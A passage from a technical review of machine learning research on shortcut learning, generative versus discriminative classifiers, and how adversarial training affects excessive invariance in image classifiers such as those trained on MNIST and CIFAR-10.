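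*Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, a 2023 analysis of gradients and cross-entropy, attributes the fault of cross-entropy to a different cause, the tendency of ordinary training to seek the largest margin, as in the linear example. In the analysis, networks relied on a shortcut even though another feature predicted every training label perfectly. They classified most examples by the shortcut and memorised the exceptions. Their training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so they had not simply got stuck before learning the task. If this explanation is right, a loss could also help by changing which margins it rewards, without any penalty on nuisance variables.

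### Keeping more information between layers

In *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow*, Shen, Li and Liu (2019) tried to stop an ordinary convolutional network from discarding features. They added small networks that estimated the mutual information between neighbouring layers, and trained the classifier to increase it. The added networks are needed only during training.

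They tested it on their own version of textured shiftMNIST and recorded how often the answer matched the digit and how often it matched the texture:

| Network | Matches the digit | Matches the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 12.44% | 95.07% |
| Information-flow loss, best for digits | 54.54% | 40.41% |
| Information-flow loss, best for textures | 31.78% | 69.00% |

The comparable figure for digits with independence cross-entropy is 40.01%. But Shen and colleagues chose their best network using validation images with random textures, which amounts to using information about the shift. Choosing the network for textures instead reduced digit accuracy by almost 23 points, with the same loss and training images.

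Shen and colleagues argue that about 50% is the best result we should expect, since the training data doesn't determine whether the task is to read digits or textures. An even split between the two cues would give slightly more, 55%, because the cues agree on one test image in ten and half of the other answers would be right (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The digit result of 54.54% is almost exactly that, as we would expect on the third view when the cue is misleading rather than absent.

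### Classifying with a model of the whole input

A generative classifier takes the idea further by learning the probability of an image given a label, p(x | y), instead of the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). It then uses Bayes' rule to choose the class with the highest p(x | y)p(y). Because it has to model every pixel, it can't reach its lowest loss by using only a shortcut.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared this approach with ordinary classifiers on five datasets. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify an image, they added noise to it, had the model predict that noise once for each possible class, and chose the class whose prediction had the smallest error. For text, they tried each class's marker at the start and chose the one that made the rest of the text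 most probable.

Two of the datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA. The others were Camelyon, with tissue slides from three hospitals in training and a fourth in the test; FMoW, with satellite images that shift across regions and time; and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments. All models started from random weights, and the researchers chose their settings by accuracy on unshifted data. The table gives accuracy under the shift, for the worst group where the dataset has groups:

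| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The middle column gives the best result among ordinary training and three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. One of the three, last-layer retraining, had no labels for the cue and could only balance the classes, so this comparison tests it under less favorable conditions than Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments did.

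The generative classifier did best in every comparison, though by only half a point on CelebA. The large gain on Waterbirds may be weaker evidence about shortcuts than it seems, because accuracy on unshifted data also rose, from 88.8% to 96.8%, and a discriminative model with accuracy that high would be expected to do about as well under the shift. FMoW showed the same pattern. On CelebA and CivilComments, generative classifiers did better under the shift than discriminative ones with the same accuracy on unshifted data, which is stronger evidence that the two learn different things. However, accuracy on unshifted data fell from 90.6% to 79.8% on CivilComments.

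Model size is another possible explanation. The diffusion model had 395 million weights, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Larger ResNets did no better, though they were still much smaller than the diffusion model. On CivilComments, the generative classifier was the smaller of the two.

Li and colleagues also measured the size of the training signal on CivilComments. The signal from comments that fit the shortcut quickly vanished for the discriminative model but rose slightly over training for the generative model. This is good evidence for the mechanism behind gradient starvation, and for the first view's claim that cross-entropy stops rewarding further learning too soon.

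A further test moved the class marker to the end of the text, so the network had to predict all the words and then the label. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% from predicting the label alone, while the same architecture with the marker at the start reached 61.4%. Learning to model the input was evidently not enough unless the words also influenced the classification through p(x | y).

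*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024) found that classifiers made from text-to-image models were very human-like. One of them, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99%. But these models were trained on large collections of captioned images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### When the shortcut is the most consistent feature

Li and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers favour the features that agree most consistently with the label. They studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. In their example, the intended feature is close to +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the shortcut has the right sign 90% of the time.

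The method divides the difference between the class averages by the variance within a class. With unlimited data, the intended feature then contributes 2/0.15² = 88.9 to the score. If the shortcut is right with probability ρ, its contribution is

(2ρ − 1) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

This is 4.4 for ρ = 0.9, whatever the size of the shortcut's signal, so the intended feature dominates. It rises to 49.5 for ρ = 0.99 and 499.5 for ρ = 0.999, and grows without limit as the shortcut becomes perfect. The shortcut starts to dominate at about 99.4%. In shiftMNIST, the pixel and the textures always indicate the correct label in training, while handwriting varies, so a preference for consistency favours the wrong feature.

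The shortcut's consistency can give it an advantage even when it has many exceptions. When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the intended feature to 0.6, that feature's contribution fell to 5.6. The generative method then did worse than its discriminative counterpart, both with and without the shift.

This linear method could still cope with a missing cue, since each feature contributes separately and the strokes would then decide. More flexible models have another way to fail. In binary shiftMNIST, a generative model could learn

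p(x | y) = p(pixel | y) · p(strokes | pixel).

It accounts for the whole image, and it fits the training data as well as a model that links the strokes directly to the label, because the pixel always matches the label in training. Without the pixel, however, the second factor no longer depends on y, so every class gets the same score and the strokes don't affect the answer. Modelling all of x forces a network to learn about the strokes but not to connect them with the label.

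Diffusion models may partly avoid this problem. At high noise levels neither the pixel nor the strokes are visible, so the label is the only clue to both, and the model has to learn how the strokes depend on the label. On textured shiftMNIST a diffusion classifier should still fail, because the denoising error includes every pixel and the misleading texture covers far more pixels than the strokes do.

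### A planted patch

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, tested a generative classifier with a planted cue. They used photographs from CelebA and pasted a blue patch of 10 by 10 pixels onto 90% of the training images of blond people. In the test they put the patch on all blond people, on nobody, or on everyone who was not blond:

| Classifier | Patch on blond people | No patch | Patch on the others |
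|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.83% | 90.90% | 4.45% |
| Generative, p(x given y) | 93.52% | 61.19% | 3.95% |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.57% | 91.82% | 87.24% |

The generative classifier was no better than the ordinary one when the patch moved to the wrong class, and much worse when there was no patch. Only blond people had patches in training, so a missing patch is evidence that someone is not blond, whereas removing the patch in binary shiftMNIST is neutral.

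Yang and colleagues worked with variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They are weaker generative models than the diffusion models Li and colleagues used, so model quality may explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 3.95%, which requires the model to classify images by the patch almost every time.

### How little the label matters to a generative model

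Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) identified a more general difficulty in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to shortens its description by at most 3.32 bits. Their model of CIFAR-10 needed 3.47 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or about 10,700 bits in all, so a model can ignore the label and lose only 0.03% of its score.

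Their invertible classifier reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but just 56.8% on CIFAR-10 when trained only to model images. Adding a classification loss raised these figures to 99.0% and 83.2%. A version that gave the logits their own variables, as in Jacobsen and colleagues' split between z_s and z_n, reached 99.3% and 84.0%. These models therefore needed a classification term to perform well, but such a term again rewards the network for using whichever feature predicts the label most easily.

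MNIST was also an unusually favourable case. When Fetaya and colleagues blended two MNIST digits from different classes, the model correctly gave the blends a low probability. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the model gave the blends a slightly higher probability than the real images. They then placed MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The classifier still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it now had the same problem with blends as the CIFAR-10 model. The added variety in the backgrounds, which is unrelated to the class, was enough to cause the failure. The gains from independence cross-entropy on MNIST therefore may not carry over to photographs.

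They also proved that a generative classifier can be almost perfect by the usual measures and still make confident mistakes close to ordinary data. In their example, one class lies mostly in a thin shell around a ball, with a few points inside the ball. The model spreads the class evenly over the shell and the ball. In high dimensions, nearly all of that volume is in the shell, so the model is almost exactly right overall, but it gives the class far too little probability inside the ball. Moving an input slightly inwards can then turn a correct answer into a confident error. Training on likelihood hardly penalises these mistakes because the training data rarely include points inside the ball.

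### A dispute over text

*Generative vs Discriminative* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) challenged Li and colleagues' conclusion. Kasa and colleagues repeated the toy problem with two neural networks of nearly equal size, one with 17,410 weights that predicted the label and one with 18,440 that modelled the features of each class. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy at every training-set size they tried. Its performance also fell nearly to the level of guessing as they added irrelevant features, which it had to model and the other network could ignore. They think linear discriminant analysis had an unfair advantage in the earlier comparison because its assumptions matched the way the data were generated.

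They then rewrote film reviews so that positive ones were usually in Gen Z slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training reviews followed this pattern, GPT-2, a generative model, had a worst-group accuracy close to zero, compared with about 27% for BERT, a discriminative model. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the controlled toy problem is better evidence about the effect of the loss.

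The two groups of researchers reached opposite results on CivilComments. Kasa and colleagues' medium-sized generative model had a worst-group accuracy of 27.1%, compared with 43.3% for BERT. Putting the label at the end of the text raised the generative model's worst-group accuracy to 52.9%, but in Li and colleagues' experiment the version with the label at the start did better.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from class imbalance. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, a weighted F1 score (another measure of accuracy) of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of zero. If 88.6% of the comments are harmless, a classifier that labels every comment harmless would get exactly these scores. Such a classifier ignores the content of the comments, so it hasn't learned a demographic shortcut. Li and colleagues chose their models by an accuracy that counts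 both classes equally, which discourages this solution and would also help explain their lower overall accuracy of 79.8%. The dispute therefore doesn't settle which loss makes text classifiers rely less on shortcuts, but it shows that generative training doesn't automatically protect against them.

### Discarding the logits

Chroma-VAE, which did well in the patch experiment, takes almost the opposite approach to independence cross-entropy. Yang and colleagues split an autoencoder's code into two parts. Both help to reconstruct the image, but the first classifier uses only one. Because that part is small and the shortcut is easy to encode, the shortcut tends to end up there. They then discard that part and train a new classifier on the other. The new classifier therefore depends on label information in the nuisance variables (the part the first classifier didn't use), which independence cross-entropy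 tries to remove.

On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, the first classifier was right 14.5% of the time and the second 72.4%, close to the 75% maximum for a classifier that uses only the digit. The method also worked when the cue predicted the label perfectly in training. On images that paired a 0 or 1 with a coat or dress, worst-group accuracy rose from below 1% to 73.8%, although the training images gave no indication of which half mattered.

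That result does not contradict the third view, though it seems to, because the method supplies the missing information by assuming that the simplest predictive feature is the wrong one. If the task had been to read the digits, the method would have put them in the part it discards. Yang and colleagues also suggest choosing the size of each part by inspecting reconstructed images, to check that the shortcut is in the first part and the intended feature in the second. This check requires already knowing which feature is the shortcut.

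## Does training against small perturbations make invariance worse?

Jacobsen and colleagues designed independence cross-entropy to make a network respond to more of what distinguishes the classes. Adversarial training, a far more common method, does nearly the opposite. It deliberately makes a network more invariant by teaching it to keep its answer when an attacker changes the image slightly. If networks are already too invariant, as the first view holds, adversarial training could worsen the problem.

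### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image within a size limit ε:

min over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ].

The training program alternates between attacking the network and improving it:

1. Take a batch of images and compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss.
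2. Move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, without exceeding the limit, and repeat this several times. The usual method for this search is projected gradient descent (PGD).
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.

The limit on a perturbation can apply to the number of altered pixels (ℓ0), the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) or the largest change in any one pixel (ℓ∞). With pixel values from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ limit is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10.

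Adversarial training in effect adds a huge number of labelled images to the training set, because the altered images keep their original labels. These labels are right if ε is small enough, and the network then learns something true about the oracle, but some of them are wrong if ε is too large.

Less sensitivity does not have to mean more invariance, even though a network that answers "3" to everything is both perfectly stable and completely invariant. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point this out for linear functions in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose a function multiplies changes in one direction by 10 and changes in another by 0.01. Cutting the 10 to 1 while keeping the 0.01 makes the function less sensitive but no more invariant to changes in the second direction. If adversarial training does worsen invariance, there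 must be some further reason.

### When the permitted change is too large

Tramèr and colleagues find that reason in the way researchers measure distance. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Pixel distances are not aligned. Take the 3 from their opening illustration, which becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, and suppose that moving it sideways alters 100 pixels. Then no limit on the number of altered pixels gives the right answer for both images:

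| Network keeps its answer for changes of up to | The moved 3, 100 pixels away | The 5, 20 pixels away |
|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | not protected | can be right |
| 50 pixels | not protected | must be wrong |
| 100 pixels | right | must be wrong |

An aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. With an aligned distance, we could classify any new image using only one reference image per class, since the new image would always be closest to the reference for its own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance, which is 0 between images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

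*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) seems to contradict this. It measured how far apart images of different classes are in four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found separations of 3 to 7 times the usual perturbation limit. A network could therefore be both accurate and robust on the images in these datasets.

But people can label images that no dataset contains. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so two different digits usually differ by almost 1 in at least one pixel. A blend 40% of the way from the first digit to the second is within 0.4 of the first at every pixel, yet a person may read it as the second. Even within a dataset, separation doesn't guarantee alignment. An image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own class, as *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes.

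### Changing the digit within the limit

To find out whether this matters in practice, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits until people read them differently. Human labels are expensive, so they made one set of images without consulting any network and then tested many networks on it. For sparse changes, which alter only a few pixels, the attack works as follows:

1. Take a test image, say of an 8, and all the training images with a different label, leaving out the least typical fifth.
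2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize these images slightly, and find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It might be a 3.
3. Sort the differing pixels into clusters and try changing only some of the clusters.
4. Use an image generator to judge which of the results is a plausible digit of the new class.

The successful images differed from the originals in an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. For ℓ∞ limits, the attack blends the original with a digit from another class as far as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor.

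Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. All the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling can't explain much of what follows. The table shows how often the altered images changed people's answer:

| Permitted change | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 55% | not reported |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

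Tramèr and colleagues say they required 70% of raters to agree on a new label. For the sparse attack, they report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus. These add up to 107, but there were only 100 images. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, an earlier version of the same study, gives 48, 34 and 18. The 55 probably includes images for which the new label was only the most common answer, the looser rule used in both papers to select images for testing networks.

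### How often networks agreed with people

For the images that changed people's answer, Tramèr and colleagues recorded how often each network gave the new label. Five of the six networks had some defence against sensitivity-based attacks. Two had adversarial training. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") classifies with a generative model of each digit, Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white, and the Fourier network uses a method designed for sparse changes. The first column of figures gives accuracy under an ordinary sensitivity-based attack on up to 25 pixels, and the others give agreement with people:

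| Network | Accuracy, 25-pixel attack | Agreement, sparse | Agreement, up to 0.3 | Agreement, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Fourier | 45% | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 40% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All the defended networks agreed with people less often than the undefended one. Among the defended networks, though, the more robust ones did not always agree with people less. Binary-ABS resisted the 25-pixel attack best but agreed with people on sparse changes more often than two less robust networks did. The figures for changes of up to 0.3 come from only 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images.

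The size of the gap also depends on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 version agreed with people on 54% of the sparse changes, slightly less than ABS or the network with ℓ∞ adversarial training. The 2020 version used a ResNet-18, which agreed on 80%, while the figures for the other two networks stayed the same. The six networks differ in so many ways that comparing them gives weak evidence that robustness itself causes the gap.

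In a better test, Tramèr and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, trained networks with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4, and found that larger limits reduced agreement with people. Even limits below 0.1 reduced it somewhat. The unwanted invariance also extended to larger changes than the protection did. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under a sensitivity-based attack of size 0.3, but it already did worse than an undefended network on the invariance-based images.

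Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) independently found the same trade-off in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They tested a small convolutional network on the hand-made images. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 raised its accuracy under sensitivity-based attacks from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%. They then trained on both kinds of adversarial example at once, adding 500 invariance-based images that ten people had labelled. This raised agreement to 71.0%, recovering more than half of the loss, but lowered accuracy under sensitivity-based attacks to 79.0%.

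The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained their undefended network on invariance-based images, its accuracy on ordinary test digits was 95.0% with human labels but only 7.9% with labels that the attack had assigned automatically. This fits the third view, since the improvement required information from the oracle about images outside the original training set.

### A correct proof and a wrong answer

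Some defences come with a proof, called a certificate, that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested one that certifies 87% accuracy on MNIST for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On their 100 images altered automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's labels on 12%.

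These are almost exactly the figures we would expect from a network that never changes its answer. People changed theirs on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so such a network would agree with them on 63% and 12%. The results therefore depend more on the images than on this particular network. Any network with such a certificate would do about as badly, because the proof guarantees that it keeps the original label even where people no longer accept it. The 63% also can't be compared with the agreement table, which leaves out the images that didn't change people's answer.

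### Over-robust features

Surprisingly, networks this stable can still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that MNIST must contain over-robust features, which predict the label and change little even when the image changes a lot, but are not what people use. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST this count helps identify an 8, and changing pixels by 0.4 hardly affects it because most pixels start close to 0 or 1. For digits in general, it would presumably be a poor predictor of the class.

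They show the effect in an artificial task. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives these inputs:

- x₁ = z/2
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
- x₃ to x_(d+2), each drawn from a bell curve with mean z/√d and variance k.

The oracle uses only the sign of x₁. When k is 100, x₂ matches z 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. But tidying a dataset, as the makers of MNIST did by centring the digits, can make irrelevant features more predictive than they are elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues model this by lowering k to slightly above 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches z 95.5% of the time.

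A classifier that uses only x₂ is then very accurate on the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. If x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 1, subtracting 0.6 from x₁ flips the oracle's label but leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. An ordinary classifier that maximises accuracy is instead too sensitive. Because the task also includes a few wrong labels, this classifier gains a little accuracy by using the many weak inputs too. With d = 10,000, their averages are only 0.01 away from zero, so moving each of them by 0.02 reverses the evidence they provide. The same dataset can therefore produce a classifier that is too sensitive or too invariant, depending on the training method.

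The class-coding pixel in shiftMNIST is a high-contrast feature much like x₂. Adversarial training should favour such a pixel over faint or variable strokes, which may be why Wu and colleagues found that it gave no protection against their one-pixel shortcut.

On this explanation, the cause is in the data, although Jacobsen and Behrmann, who helped propose it, had earlier blamed cross-entropy. The remedy is to randomise the irrelevant features (here x₂ and the weak inputs) during training, which the third view also recommends.

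For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues tried a partial version of this by letting the attacker rotate and shift each digit before adding noise. Training with large noise limits then became harder, as they had expected, because the network would have had to give the original label to images that people read differently. The networks trained this way agreed with people more often than those trained without the augmentation. With large limits, they still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, so the augmentation reduced the excessive invariance but did not remove it.

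### Robust networks have fewer look-alikes

The results so far suggest that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. Experiments that match a network's inner activations suggest the reverse.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted one photograph until it gave nearly the same penultimate-layer activations as a second. With a standard ResNet-50 this was easy, and the adjusted photograph often still looked like the original. With a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with ℓ2 perturbations, the adjusted photograph came to resemble the second. This also happened when the second photograph showed an object from a class not in the training data.

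Engstrom and colleagues also limited how much the first photograph could change. The robust network's activations then stayed well away from the target's until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. So training on small changes also affected the network's response to large ones. Nanda and colleagues' results on metamers also suggest this, since people overwhelmingly matched the robust network's images to the target.

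Matching penultimate-layer activations, as these experiments do, is a stricter condition than matching logits, because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations at that layer and only nine logits in Engstrom and colleagues' main experiment. Tramèr and colleagues describe the matched layer as the logits and regard the two sets of findings as compatible. Their own argument concerns only the network's final answer for images within ε of a given image, not the activations at earlier layers.

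### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared networks across the whole space of possible images. For a class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which it gives that class with a probability above 0.9:

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

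For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, one dimension for each colour value. To sample the set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They then measure how the samples vary. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction and D if the variation is the same in all D directions. For three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, so the samples vary about as broadly as they would with equal variance in two directions.

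| Images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, which had no accuracy under attack | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 |
| Natural photographs of one class | about 10 |

Among 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower participation ratios. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, showed the same trend. The gap between networks and photographs was even larger for ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a maximum of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

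Most of the sampled images looked like noise. The exceptions all came from the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest ratios. One network produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

### Why a larger set is closer to everything

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with adversarial examples. They replace the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in the D-dimensional space, and estimate its squared distance from a random image:

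expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The 6 comes from the difference between two random pixel values, which has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing makes up this difference, so each direction adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a distance of about R.

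With D = 3,072 and d = 10, the first term is 510, nearly the same as the squared distance of 512 between two random images. With d = 3,072, the first term is zero, leaving only the second, and Salvatore and colleagues report a total of about 50. With the semi-axes from their simulation, which range from 6 to 30, the formula gives a total of about 11, probably because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so overstates how far it extends in the short directions.

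Even a squared distance of 11 is more than a typical attack could cover, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives only 3. The model therefore explains why higher dimension brings a class closer, but not why it comes close enough for an attack to succeed. Measurements on real networks are better evidence for that. From random starting images, the squared distance to the perceptual manifold was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for the highest.

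Strictly, these sets have all 3,072 dimensions in every network, because the class probability is continuous and a tiny change to any pixel of a sample leaves the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread. The samples start as noise, which varies equally in every direction, and they keep most of this variation if the search doesn't move them far. So a ratio of 3,060 largely reflects how close almost any noise image is to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

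The threshold could also exaggerate the contrast between networks. When robust networks classify a CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, they typically give the correct class a probability of only 60 to 70%, while standard networks often give it 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects unusually convincing images for a robust network but ordinary ones for a standard network.

Salvatore and colleagues describe their finding as a misalignment between human and machine perception. They do not mention excessive invariance, so reading the finding that way is an inference, though a natural one. If a network confidently labels both a photograph of a cat and noise as "cat", its answer has stayed the same even though the content that matters to people is gone. By this measure, robust networks are much less invariant than standard ones, but still far more invariant than people seem to be.

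### Near the data and far from it

The two groups of results are compatible because they concern different regions of input space. Tramèr and colleagues studied images close to real digits, while Salvatore and colleagues started from noise.

We can see how both could be right by placing images on a line from 0 to 100. Suppose that real 3s lie at 50 and that people read everything from 46 to 54 as a 3:

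| | Answers "3" near the data | Answers "3" elsewhere | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46 to 54 | nowhere | 8 |
| Standard network | 49 to 51 | 5 to 30 and 70 to 95 | 52 |
| Robust network | 44 to 56 | nowhere | 12 |

The standard network is too sensitive near the data, because it stops outputting "3" at 48, where people still see a 3. Far from the data, it is much too invariant. The robust network has far less excessive invariance overall, but it has some in a new place, at 45 and 55, where people see something else. An attacker limited to small changes would therefore find more invariance-based examples for the robust network, while someone who samples the whole line would find more for the standard one.

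The size of the limit also matters. Tramèr and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.4, which often altered what people saw. The networks in Salvatore and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison faced attacks of about 0.03, which should rarely do so. Larger limits would probably cause the same problem for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and some defences are designed to withstand changes of 32/255.

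Adversarial training can increase excessive invariance close to the data, particularly when the perturbation limit is too large, while reducing it elsewhere. Neither result shows what would happen on shiftMNIST. Removing the class-coding pixel changes one pixel by more than an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 allows, and the effect depends on whether the network has learned the digit's strokes.

### Does adversarial training favour shortcuts?

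A more direct question for shiftMNIST is whether adversarial training makes a network rely more on task-irrelevant features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) starts with linear regression. The worst perturbation of size at most ε raises the absolute error on each example by ε times a norm of the weights. This is the Euclidean norm for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model toward features that allow small weights.

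Suppose the intended feature and a cue both predict the label perfectly. The table compares three ways of getting the same output:

| Weights | Penalty for ℓ2 attacks | Penalty for ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only: 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, equally strong: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Cue only, three times as strong: 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With ℓ2 attacks, adding the cue helps even if it is no stronger than the intended feature, because the attacker has to divide the permitted change between the two. With ℓ∞ attacks, the attacker can change both features by the full permitted amount, so the cue helps only if its signal is stronger.

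In the earlier linear example, where the pixel was three times as strong as the digit, ordinary training left the digit with a tenth of the margin, and the weights with the smallest ℓ∞ penalty would leave it with none. This supports the second view, because training against perturbations only strengthens the preference for a strong signal.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet-9, in which photographs of objects have new backgrounds. They measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. It fell more than in standard networks for nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. One ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its original accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard version. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger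 gap than the standard networks. These results match the linear theory quite well, including the weaker effect of ℓ∞ training.

They also gave CIFAR-10 photographs a slight red or green tint that partly predicted the class. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the trained network was under attack, provided that the test images had the same tints. A high robustness score on i.i.d. test images may therefore come partly from a shortcut such as the tint, and would not measure how well the network performs without it.

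The effect isn't always harmful. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked for the conditions that determine whether it helps or harms. Their model has an intended feature, which always indicates the right class, and a cue, which indicates the right class with probability ζ. Each has a separability m. For a feature that is a single number, m is the squared distance of the class average from zero, divided by the variance within a class. For example, a feature with class averages of +2 and −2 and a variance of 1 has m = 4.

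To make the mathematics manageable, they trained one linear classifier, used it to create small perturbations of the training data, and trained a second classifier on the result. They then compared the second classifier with the first on test data in which the cue no longer predicted the class:

| Training data | Effect of ℓ∞ perturbations on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cue moderately correlated with the class | often an improvement |
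| Cue strongly correlated, intended feature more separable | can be an improvement |
| Cue strongly correlated and more separable | a decline |

ℓ2 perturbations showed no consistent benefit and did harm when a strongly correlated cue was also the more separable feature. Standard adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave similar results. All the experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data, because Wang and colleagues had no good way to measure or control separability in real images.

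On this account, shiftMNIST is close to the worst case for adversarial training. The pixel predicts the class perfectly and does not vary within a class, so its separability has no upper limit. Adversarial training should therefore make a network rely more on the pixel. In Waterbirds, the background does not always match the type of bird and varies from image to image, so the effect of adversarial training could depend on how easy the birds are to tell apart.
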